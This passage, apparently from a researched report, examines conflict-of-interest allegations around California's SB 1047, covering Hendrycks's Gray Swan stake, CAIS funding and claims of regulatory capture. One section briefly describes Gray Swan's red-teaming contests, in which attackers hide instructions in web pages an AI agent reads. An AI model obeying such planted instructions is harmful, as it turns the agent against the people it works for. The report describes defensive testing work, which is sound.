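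As head of CAIS, Hendrycks probably influenced the advice its lobbying arm gave, but Gorrell didn't need to prove this to show a conflict of interest. Hendrycks was urging legislators to pass the bill while he owned part of a company it might help, which would have been a conflict even if he had never seen a draft. His part in the drafting matters more to the question of bias, but the audit mandate is weak evidence of that because the privacy committee presented it as its own amendment.

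The claim that Hendrycks would gain power over safety standards has the least support. Under the bill's July text, the Frontier Model Division would have issued the state's guidance, and developers would have written their own protocols. Gray Swan could have set the standard only if most developers chose its tests and regulators or courts then treated those tests as the normal way to show reasonable care. This does happen with successful products, but it was very unlikely for a company in its first week of public business, and competitors could have offered other tests.

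### How much money the bill might have brought in

A simple calculation gives some idea of the sums involved. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that SB 1047 covers 8 developers, that each spends an extra $1 million a year on outside testing because of the bill, and that Gray Swan wins a quarter of this business. Its extra revenue is

8 × $1,000,000 × 0.25 = $2,000,000 a year.

The calculation multiplies the three figures, so doubling any one doubles the result. The assumption that matters most is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth. The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the other two fixed. These ranges are also invented.

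| Assumption | Low figure | Revenue | High figure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of covered developers | 4 | $1 million | 20 | $5 million |
| Gray Swan's share of the business | 5% | $0.4 million | 50% | $4 million |
| Extra spending per developer | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $20 million |

The $100 million threshold would have kept the number of covered developers small at first. Wiener said the bill was "about really the large labs", according to CalMatters. Casado thought the number would grow quickly and said he was working with private companies that would soon train models at that cost, so the table goes up to 20. Gray Swan's share is harder to guess.

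The bill's value to Gray Swan depends most on how much extra each developer would have spent because of it. A cautious company might have spent $10 million, a tenth of the minimum cost of training a covered model, to avoid a lawsuit over a catastrophe. But the bill might have added nothing. The privacy committee's staff noted that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments, and testing they would have bought anyway doesn't count as a gain from the bill. If each developer would have spent $900,000 of the $1 million without SB 1047, the bill adds $100,000 per developer, and Gray Swan's extra revenue falls from $2 million to $200,000. To show that the bill was worth a lot to Gray Swan, a critic would most need evidence of this extra spending, such as a developer's budget or a pitch to investors that mentioned California, but Gorrell's article contains none.

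Hendrycks's own gain from any extra revenue would also have depended on how investors valued the company and on the size of his stake, which neither Gorrell nor Gray Swan gave. In another invented example, if he owned 10 percent and investors valued the company at five times its revenue, an extra $2 million a year would make the company worth $10 million more and his shares $1 million more. An extra $200,000 of revenue would add $100,000 to the value of his shares. On these assumptions, his gain could have ranged from nothing to an amount that would matter to almost anybody. He might also have gained before any sales, because investors pay for expected growth and a startup's shares can rise when a helpful bill looks likely to pass.

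Alexander, a supporter, first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to make a conflict of interest out of it. After some readers questioned this, Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount", which makes $20 million a rough upper limit on its value.

Legislators might have wanted to know about even a small stake in Gray Swan when Hendrycks testified on July 2. The company was still in stealth mode that day and did not announce its launch until two weeks later. Gorrell did not accuse Hendrycks of concealing the company from legislators, and did not report whether Hendrycks had told any of them about it.

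## The divestment and what it settled

Within a week of the Pirate Wires article, Hendrycks decided to give up his stake in Gray Swan. The article, published on July 19, did not mention a plan to divest, and the company confirmed his decision on July 25. He announced on X that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid advisor. Goldman reported the post in November without dating it, but Hendrycks most likely wrote it between those two dates.

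In its July 25 statement, Gray Swan said it had no position on SB 1047 and that employees who commented on the bill did not speak for the company. It said it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and had a business model "independent from the provisions of the bill". Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and become "an unpaid advisor without equity".

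These promises didn't fully answer Gorrell's point about selling tests. Gray Swan promised not to design products for the bill's auditing requirements but made no such promise about its testing requirements. A company whose business didn't depend on the bill could also still gain from it, just as a bicycle helmet maker that does well without a helmet law can sell more once one passes.

The statement confirmed that Hendrycks had owned part of the company, which critics had until then inferred from the title "co-founder."

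### What is public about the stake

Few details of the divestment are public. Gray Swan did not say how large the stake was, what it was worth or who would receive it. It wrote that Hendrycks "has decided to divest", which does not confirm that the transfer took place. Goldman's report gives no completion date or recipient and cites no document. Private companies generally don't have to publish a list of their shareholders, so outsiders can rely only on what Hendrycks and the company say.

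His later statements are consistent with a completed divestment. In November 2024, when he became an advisor to the data-labeling company Scale AI, he told Goldman, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." If he was still advising Gray Swan at the time, the statement covered Gray Swan too. Gray Swan's other owners would have known if it was false, so lying would have been risky.

It is less clear how he gave up the shares, which matters because the possible methods have different effects:

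- If he sold them, he kept the proceeds. A buyer who expected SB 1047 to pass might even have paid extra for that reason, in which case he would have collected some of the gain that critics had accused him of seeking.
- If he gave them to a charity, he lost the money, apart from any tax deduction. A gift to CAIS would have left the organization he ran with an interest in Gray Swan.
- If he surrendered them to the company, he got nothing, and the remaining shareholders each owned a slightly larger part of it.

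Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks "gave away" equity, which would rule out a sale. But Alexander later corrected that sentence, writing only that Hendrycks "divested". A short letter from the company's lawyers giving the date, the number of shares and the recipient would have answered most of these questions.

### The $20 million error

Hendrycks's divestment is often wrongly valued at $20 million. The error comes from the sentence Alexander corrected, which cited that figure as a reason for Hendrycks's reputation as "incorruptible" and confused two events. The footnote on Astral Codex Ten clarified that Hendrycks gave up Gray Swan shares worth far less than $20 million, and that he also says he turned down $20 million in equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he advises.

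Hendrycks never owned the $20 million in xAI shares, and he probably turned them down before SB 1047 existed. In 2023 he told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. The $20 million figure comes from Hendrycks himself, but Alexander does not date the valuation. A startup's shares can multiply in value within a year, so the figure could be what the shares were worth when Hendrycks refused them or what they were worth by late 2024.

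If the account is right, he turned down millions of dollars from one AI company, which makes it less likely that he distorted the bill for a smaller sum from another.

But it also makes the Gray Swan stake harder to explain. By 2023 Hendrycks had recognized that equity in an AI company could compromise him and had found a simple way to avoid the problem, yet he held equity in Gray Swan until critics complained. Perhaps he saw a difference between a company that builds powerful AI models and one that sells protection against their misuse. Founders also usually receive shares, whereas an outside advisor has to negotiate for them.

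### What divestment could and could not change

SB 1047 was before the Legislature or the governor from February 7 to September 29, 2024. Gray Swan published its statement 66 days before Newsom vetoed the bill, and before the August amendments and the final votes. If Hendrycks transferred his shares promptly, he no longer stood to make money from them, whatever the Legislature and the governor decided.

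Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares in late July, after the Senate's first vote, the privacy committee's audit mandate and his own testimony of July 2. Gray Swan probably existed by May 7, the deadline for bids on its British contract, so he probably had a stake in it for at least eleven weeks while the bill was moving through the Legislature. Giving up the shares could not change what he stood to gain when he testified.

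In mid-August, after the stake was gone, Calvin was still presenting the audit rules as improvements. This counts slightly against the theory that the stake shaped the Action Fund's position, because if the stake had been the reason for the sponsors' interest in audits, that interest might have faded after the divestment. The evidence is only slight because dropping the audits just after the divestment would have looked like an admission that the stake had mattered, and because the Action Fund's staff had their own reasons to want audits.

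Hendrycks also kept a tie to Gray Swan, which said it looked forward to his "continued contributions to our products and services". He would therefore keep helping to build tools that developers might have bought to comply with the bill. A founder who owns no shares can still want the company to succeed, out of pride or loyalty to the people running it. But these motives are weaker than money, and disqualifying everyone who has them would exclude many of the people who know how to test an AI model.

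Hendrycks had other options before July 25. The table compares them with what he did.

| Remedy | Effect on the July 2 testimony | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the stake before testifying | Legislators could have taken it into account | The stake |
| Recusal | Someone else would have testified | The stake, and his influence inside CAIS |
| Never holding a stake | He would have had no shares to gain from | Personal ties to the company |
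| Divesting in late July | None | Personal ties, and doubts about the earlier months |

Disclosure would have required the least of Hendrycks. Gray Swan was still operating in secret on July 2, but he could have told the committee, without naming the company, that he owned part of an unannounced AI security business. Legislators could then have asked what it sold. He would still have owned the shares, and legislators might not have known how much to discount his testimony, but Pirate Wires would have had much less to expose two weeks later.

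Recusal would have hurt the campaign more than divestment did. Hendrycks would have had to let someone else from CAIS testify and advise on the bill, and the campaign would have lost a prominent technical expert. Outsiders would also have struggled to confirm that the director of CAIS was staying out of its most important political project. He could have withdrawn from just the discussions of testing and audits, but these were so central to SB 1047 that he would have had little left to discuss.

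Hendrycks would have been best protected by holding no stake from the start, as at xAI. A later case shows the advantage of giving up equity before speaking. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears about AI safety two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. People could still dispute his warning, but he had given up the shares before most of them heard it, whereas Hendrycks still owned his stake when legislators heard from him.

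### Good faith or concession

People who trusted Hendrycks could take the divestment as proof of good faith. The best argument for this reading starts from the critics' theory that SB 1047 would make Gray Swan much more valuable. In July 2024, Pirate Wires expected the bill to pass the Legislature easily and thought the only question was whether Newsom would veto it. If the critics were right, Hendrycks gave up his shares when a large gain looked close.

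He could also have kept the shares and stopped campaigning. The bill had two other sponsors and a determined author, so it might well have passed without him, and he would have benefited as a shareholder if it had. Instead he gave up the shares and kept campaigning, which suggests that he cared more about the bill, or about his standing as an advocate, than about the money. The strength of this evidence depends on facts that are not public. It would be strong if he surrendered a valuable stake for nothing, and very weak if he sold a small one at a good price.

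The divestment does not show that Hendrycks had shaped the bill to help Gray Swan, or that the company had planned to profit from it. Gray Swan conceded only that there might be an appearance of conflict. A person may give up a stake over a baseless charge, just as companies often settle lawsuits they expect to win because fighting would cost more.

The timing supports a narrower criticism. If the appearance of a conflict was worth avoiding on July 25, it was also worth avoiding on July 2, when Hendrycks spoke to legislators. Between those dates, the company and his role in it became public and people began to object. A June email in which he told Wiener's office about the company, or discussed divesting, would largely answer this criticism. Without such evidence, the most natural explanation is that he did not take the problem seriously enough until others pointed it out, and then dealt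 with it quickly. That would be a lapse of judgment, a much less serious charge than using a safety bill to make money.

### Gray Swan without SB 1047

The veto showed how Gray Swan would do without the law that was supposed to create its market. A month later, Gray Swan (2024) described its work as "bulletproofing AI models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that by October 2026 the company was helping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release.

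The contest takes place on Arena, a platform that Gray Swan opened in September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. Participants compete for prizes by trying to make AI models break their own rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 round, in which attackers hid instructions in material, such as web pages, that an AI agent would come across while doing a task. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

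Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announced a $40 million funding round for Gray Swan in May 2026, led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. Magarac Venture Partners, an existing investor, also took part, so the company had raised money before, though Link does not say how much. By then Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, and its work had been cited in 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

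Other companies in the field have also found investors. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, partly to protect AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). A business whose AI agent can read its email and run its software has good reason to worry about the agent being hijacked, whether or not any law requires testing.

Gray Swan also seems to have kept its promise to stay out of compliance auditing. The three products Link describes are Shade, Arena and the newer Cygnal, which monitors AI systems in use and blocks dangerous behavior. None of them checks whether a developer has followed a law.

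Gorrell was right, though, that the company's tests would have been relevant to the bill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results with 78 model reports, measures how well models' safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Such weapons were among the main risks the bill covered, so a developer could have pointed to the results as evidence of reasonable care, much as developers now cite Gray Swan's work in their system cards.

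All this is good evidence that Gray Swan didn't need SB 1047 to find customers. OpenAI's business is somewhat weaker evidence than the rest, because Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. His board seat does not show that he won Gray Swan any work, however. Even without OpenAI, the customers and sponsors include several of the developers the bill was most likely to cover.

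It is much harder to say how much the bill would have added to Gray Swan's revenue. Newsom vetoed it, so the company's actual revenue shows only what it earned without the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI developers paid Gray Swan $10 million in 2026. If they were already buying nearly all the tests that SB 1047 would have led them to buy, the law might have raised this to $10.5 million, a gain of $500,000 for the year. If it had made them test more often and keep better records, they might have paid $20 million, a gain of $10 million. Actual revenue would be $10 million in either case, so it could not show how much the law would have added.

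Businesses still faced regulation after the veto. Link told potential customers that "with global regulatory frameworks tightening", the costs of deploying insecure AI were rising quickly. In 2024 Gray Swan had called its business independent of SB 1047, but two years later it was using regulation as a selling point. The two statements are consistent because the first was about a single bill, but some of the company's customers may have been complying with other laws or preparing for new ones.

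Hendrycks's current relationship with Gray Swan is unclear. The company's *Research-First AI Security* page lists Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders, along with two other executives, but not Hendrycks. The page covers only leadership, so he may still be an advisor.

The shares Hendrycks gave up may have become valuable. Link does not give the valuation at which investors bought in, but if their $40 million bought a fifth of Gray Swan, which is only a guess, the company was worth $200 million and each 1 percent of it $2 million. Gray Swan reached its May 2026 value without SB 1047, so Hendrycks could have made money from his stake without the bill. Neither he nor his critics could have known that in July 2024, when the company had just launched and a law requiring its likely customers to test their models would have looked like a considerable help.

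## Claims about the sponsors' philanthropic funding and advisory roles

Hendrycks answered a charge about his own money by giving up his shares in Gray Swan. Other critics cared more about who had paid for the campaign. Dean W. Ball, a writer on technology policy, made their case at length in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which Pirate Wires published in August 2024. He wrote only a few lines about Gray Swan and spent much of the article on effective altruism.

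### Ball's case against the sponsors

Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how money or time can do the most good. Many of them give to global health charities. Others have concluded that nothing matters more than preventing human extinction, and they think AI could cause it. Open Philanthropy funds both global health work and efforts to prevent extinction.

Ball argued that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators wanted to regulate AI but didn't know how. Almost all the groups then working on AI policy drew their leaders and money largely from effective altruism, and legislators turned to them "because they were the only ones who showed up". The U.S. Senate later held forums with more than 150 people of differing views, and its AI working group largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation. According to Ball, California did nothing similar, and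 Wiener relied on CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

If one donor pays for most of the available experts, a legislator who consults five of them may hear the same opinion five times and mistake it for a consensus, even if no one is corrupt. Politico had raised the same worry about Congress in October 2023, when it reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, told Politico there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

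Ball's account of Wiener's motives is weaker. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that money by the time it sponsored SB 10, one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball concluded that Wiener's agreement with effective altruists about AI was no surprise. But by Ball's own account, Wiener had championed YIMBY causes since at least 2018, and the money went to an advocacy group rather than to Wiener. Agreeing with a donor about housing also doesn't commit him to any view of AI.

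Scott Alexander gave a more ordinary explanation on Astral Codex Ten. A former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously, and Wiener later went to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed the technology. If that is right, people worried about AI did influence Wiener, as Ball said, but by talking to him.

Ball also wrote that people who help draft a law are often well placed to get a gatekeeping job enforcing it. Someone close to the sponsors could well have filled the AI safety expert's seat on the Board of Frontier Models and gained influence over the rules, though the board's ban on financial interests would have applied to them.

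### Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that they have given more than $4 billion through it. On November 18, 2025, the organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

Two of its grant records, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, together list four grants to CAIS.

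| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| 2022 or 2023 | $1,433,000 | A fellowship for philosophers, and prizes at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

The four grants total $12,485,288, so the Pirate Wires figure of around $10 million was too low. Gorrell and Ball may have missed the exit grant, since the other three add up to $10.6 million.

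Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists the April 2023 grant in its records, as *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. A charity can spend general support on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy described the 2022 grant as supporting only technical research and "field-building", or bringing more people into the subject. From April 2023 it added "advocacy". Months before Wiener announced that he planned to legislate, the funder therefore knew that some of its money might support political work.

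The critics were right that CAIS depended on one donor at first. It formed in April 2022 and took in $6,660,060 that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a page drawn from tax filings. The November grant equals 77 percent of that sum if CAIS recorded all of it in 2022. If the grant for philosophers came in the same year, the two together equal 99 percent.

Open Philanthropy made its last grant to CAIS nearly four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. It was an exit grant, meant to give CAIS time to find other funding, and Open Philanthropy expected it to cover about a year of operations. The money would have lasted until roughly October 2024, just after the veto, so Moskovitz and Tuna were probably still helping to fund CAIS while Hendrycks campaigned. But a charity has less reason to please a donor who has already decided to stop funding it.

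### The money behind the three sponsors

These grants went to CAIS, but the formal sponsor was the Action Fund. According to the Action Fund's 2024 tax return, available on the nonprofit tax data website Siviq, the fund took in $3,577,153 that year, nearly all of it in donations, up from $718,870 in 2023. It spent $2,394,762, including $501,237 in lobbying fees and $476,914 in legal fees. Hendrycks was its president, working five hours a week without pay.

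The lobbying fees cover both federal and state work and exclude the fund's own staff time, so they only roughly indicate what it spent on SB 1047. The fund's Form 635 reports to the state would show its California lobbying separately.

Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported that Google, which opposed the bill, spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, a company record for one quarter. That is 21 times the Action Fund's lobbying fees for the whole year. But LAist reported that Google's disclosure named more than 30 bills and did not break the spending down. An even split among 30 bills would come to about $360,000 each, which is less than the Action Fund's fees. Google almost certainly didn't split it evenly, and it was also in a costly fight that summer over a bill to make tech platforms pay news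 outlets. Google had far more to spend than the Action Fund, but these totals don't establish that it spent more on SB 1047.

The public version of the Action Fund's return withholds its donors' names. Federal law allows this for a 501(c)(4) group, and many advocacy groups on all sides do it. As a result, anyone can look up who supported CAIS's research but not who paid for the lobbying, which a legislator would be more interested in knowing. Nor can readers use the return to check the critics' suspicion that effective altruists paid for the campaign, or any denial of it. The Action Fund could have published a list of its large donors, with their consent.

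Tax data in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* show that the Action Fund formed in July 2023, two months before Wiener filed his intent bill. If CAIS created the fund in response to Wiener, as Calvin told Pirate Wires, Wiener must have been in touch with CAIS by that summer.

The Action Fund reported in its 2024 return that its directors, officers and key employees agree to follow a conflict-of-interest policy and "to disclose any conflicts of interest". As president, Hendrycks would have been covered by that policy, so he may have had a duty to tell the fund about his shares in Gray Swan, even though no law required him to tell the Legislature. Whether he told the fund is not public. Because the return covers all of 2024, the fund could have adopted the policy after July. The policy would also have been a fairly weak check, because the board had only two voting members, one of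 them independent.

Less is known about who funds the other two sponsors. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile commentary, reports that Encode gets money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The commentary also traces the institute's money to a network of effective altruist donors around Moskovitz. A grant record from Encode or the institute would be much better evidence for the first claim. The second claim needs separate evidence, because a donor to one group in a movement does not necessarily fund the others.

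The charge does not fit Economic Security California Action well. Alexander described it as "a generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and joked that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". On this account, the bill included the cluster, CalCompute, to secure an alliance between groups that wanted different things. Some of the nonprofit's donors may also care about extreme risks from AI, but its sponsorship makes it harder to describe all three sponsors as one donor's creation.

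### Donors with ties to Anthropic

The charge becomes one about profit if the donors stood to gain from the bill. Critics point mainly to Anthropic, and Politico documented the links as they stood in October 2023:

- Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board.
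- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive.

In February 2025, four and a half months after the veto, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from then until 2021. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so a connection to Open Philanthropy did not reliably predict a company's position on the bill. The two cases aren't equal, though, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, while Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

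The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune reports that after FTX collapsed, its stake brought in $884 million in 2024, which went to repaying customers. That money therefore could not have given the movement a reason to want the bill.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

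The promise does not remove the interest entirely, because a higher share price still means more money for the causes the donor believes in. Karnofsky's family also had an interest through Daniela Amodei, who as a co-founder presumably held shares that Moskovitz's promise did not cover.

However, a donor who wanted to enrich Anthropic would want rules that slowed its competitors and spared Anthropic, while a donor who feared extinction would want rules that bound every company able to build a dangerous model, including the one they had invested in. SB 1047 fit the second motive, because it would have applied to Anthropic on the same terms as to OpenAI, and nothing in its text favored either company.

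Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licenses that only a few companies could get. Her first objection applies to SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophes, but her second does not, since the Assembly privacy committee's staff noted that the bill created no licensing regime.

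### Hendrycks at xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks had advised xAI on safety since 2023. When the company was still a rumor, CAIS's newsletter, which he edited, warned that it would probably increase competition among AI developers and leave less time for safety. He then emailed a senior employee to ask how xAI would approach safety, which led to the job, according to TIME. In April 2025 he still received $1 a year and no equity, according to a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI.

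Under those terms, Hendrycks had no financial reason to want xAI to prosper. An adviser with an ordinary conflict of interest would also be expected to oppose regulating the company, but Hendrycks supported a bill that was likely to cover xAI's future models.

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on X on August 26, 2024, two days before the Assembly passed it, writing that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset". Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that Musk would probably be affected too, having just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Hetzner also noted that Musk had sued OpenAI twice, and a rule that burdened OpenAI might have appealed to him for that reason alone. But it's hard to see why the same duties would have burdened xAI less than its competitors. xAI was younger than OpenAI and Google, and it would have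 had to build its safety procedures while still trying to catch up.

Musk also had a long record of calling for AI regulation. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved "a lot of the credit" for the endorsement. If so, Hendrycks used his access to a company's owner to win support for regulating that company, which is normal for an advocate. The relationship gave him influence, and wanting to keep it could have made him slow to criticize xAI, but it is much less likely to have affected what he wanted from SB 1047.

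Hendrycks's advisory role at Scale AI, then valued at $14 billion, became public on November 13, 2024, more than six weeks after the veto. Goldman reported that it paid $12 a year. Hendrycks said that he and Scale had been "evaluating the safety and capabilities of models over the past year", so they were working together from the bill's introduction to its veto.

Scale is more like Gray Swan than xAI is, because it evaluates models and could have sold tests to developers complying with SB 1047. Hendrycks had no shares that would have gained from those sales. A payment from Scale to CAIS for some of their joint research would matter far more than $12 a year, but Goldman reported no such payment.

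### The companies' positions and regulatory capture

Some opponents made the bigger claim that SB 1047 was an attempt at regulatory capture by the large AI companies, meaning that they would bend regulation to serve themselves. A company can do this by supporting a rule that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. For example, a safety process that costs $5 million a year is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup that has raised $10 million out of business.

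In 2023 Levine had made the opposite argument to Politico, writing that rules for the most advanced models create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and so help startups and independent researchers. Politico found many experts who disagreed. SB 1047 fits Levine's argument below the bill's spending threshold, because a startup that spent $20 million on training a new model would have had no duties under it. The critics have a point above the threshold, where a young company training its first $100 million model would have had to set up the same procedures as Google with fewer people.

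A company that expects to gain from a law usually doesn't fight it, so the companies' positions are evidence of whether they expected to gain from SB 1047. The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against the bill, while Anthropic and Musk lobbied for it. Anthropic had withheld support from an earlier version, and after the August amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

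Different versions of the capture claim lead to different predictions.

| Who would have gained | What they should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All the largest developers | Supported the bill | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it |
| Developers that keep their models private, by driving out free downloadable ones | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support it, Meta opposes it | Only Anthropic supported it, after amendments |
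| Anthropic alone | Pressed for rules that its competitors would find hard to meet | It asked for changes that eased the bill for every developer |
| Companies that sell tests or audits | Supported the bill | Gray Swan took no position, but Hendrycks campaigned for it |

Ball argued that SB 1047 would gradually eliminate the most advanced open-source models, because a developer might be liable for crimes that strangers committed with a model it had released for download. Ball added that CAIS had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. If Ball was right about the bill's effect, companies that charge for access to private models would have lost a free competitor. OpenAI and much of Google's business would have benefited, yet both companies opposed the bill. They must have thought that their own costs and legal risks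 outweighed any benefit, or doubted there would be one.

The third version is harder to dismiss because Anthropic already had a written safety policy resembling the protocol that SB 1047 required, so complying might have cost it less than a competitor without one. Anthropic could also have gained a reputation for responsibility by supporting a bill its competitors opposed. But a company planning to use the bill against competitors would have wanted it to be strict, and Anthropic helped remove the Frontier Model Division from it.

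Alexander wrote that the opposition of three of the biggest companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". He was right about a plot by the industry's leaders, but a testing company might still have gained, since it profits from the costs that developers complain about. The companies' positions in 2024 also couldn't show what would have happened after the bill became law. Large firms that oppose a regulator often come to accept it, hire its former staff and help write its technical guidance. The Board of Frontier Models would have needed people who understood advanced AI, and many of them worked for the companies it would have overseen.

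### The accusations of 2025

The argument about hidden backers came up again over SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Calvin had moved to Encode by then, and OpenAI made the accusation this time.

Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit origins, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from several small groups that had criticized it. In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked for documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications among Encode, Musk and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also asked for everything Encode had about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

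Calvin made the matter public in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes a post in which he said of Musk that "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group also subpoenaed, complained that its subpoena was too broad. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk paid him, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI had instead asked, in effect, for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

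Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that the subpoenas were a normal part of gathering evidence. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Kwon had a reasonable point about disclosure, since a group that enters a lawsuit between two rich rivals should expect questions about whether one of them is funding it. But an incomplete list of donors isn't evidence that Musk is a donor, and Calvin's denial was specific enough that a single bank record could have disproved it. The demand for documents about SB 53, a state AI safety bill, is also hard to connect to Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's structure unless he was secretly behind the bill. OpenAI had opposed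 SB 53, so knowing how Encode had lobbied and with whom would obviously have been useful to it politically.

A judge who rules on a subpoena decides whether the documents are relevant to the case and whether the demand is too burdensome. A ruling for or against OpenAI would therefore not have shown whether Musk funded Encode or whether Encode had undisclosed donors. The evidence would be in the documents themselves, and Calvin replied that the requested documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist.

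That same month, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article, argues that a company with a clever plan to capture regulators would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. This argument is somewhat convincing for Washington but less so for California, where Anthropic supported SB 53 and the bill became law. As with SB 1047, though, Anthropic would have to meet the duties it was supporting. To support his charge, Sacks would have needed to show that SB 53 cost Anthropic's competitors more than it cost Anthropic, or that Anthropic had asked for a clause with that effect.

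Encode's critics disagree about who is behind it. OpenAI suspected Musk. The Dossier blames donors connected to Moskovitz and says the Utah legislation Encode promoted, which was modeled on SB 53, served Anthropic. Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic, and Musk and Moskovitz are not known to be partners. Encode could have more than one large donor, so both claims might be partly true, but it is more likely that each critic, without full disclosure from Encode, assumed a familiar opponent was funding it. Encode could settle at least one of these claims by publishing its donors and the amounts they gave.

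## Whether the allegations affected the votes and the veto

Pirate Wires published its charge against Hendrycks on July 19, 2024, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 ten weeks later. If the charge hurt the bill during that time, there should be evidence of it. Legislators or the governor might have cited it, opponents might have put it in their letters, supporters might have withdrawn, or Wiener might have accepted amendments meant to answer it. The same kinds of evidence should exist if the bill was hurt by the complaints about the sponsors' donors, which Ball published in August.

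### What opponents and the governor wrote

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, led the business coalition against the bill. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated August 23, five days before the Assembly voted, the coalition argued that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, that companies would stop releasing models for anyone to download, and that the federal government should write the rules. It compared SB 1047 to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with their engines. The alert did not mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan, effective altruism or who would carry out the audits.

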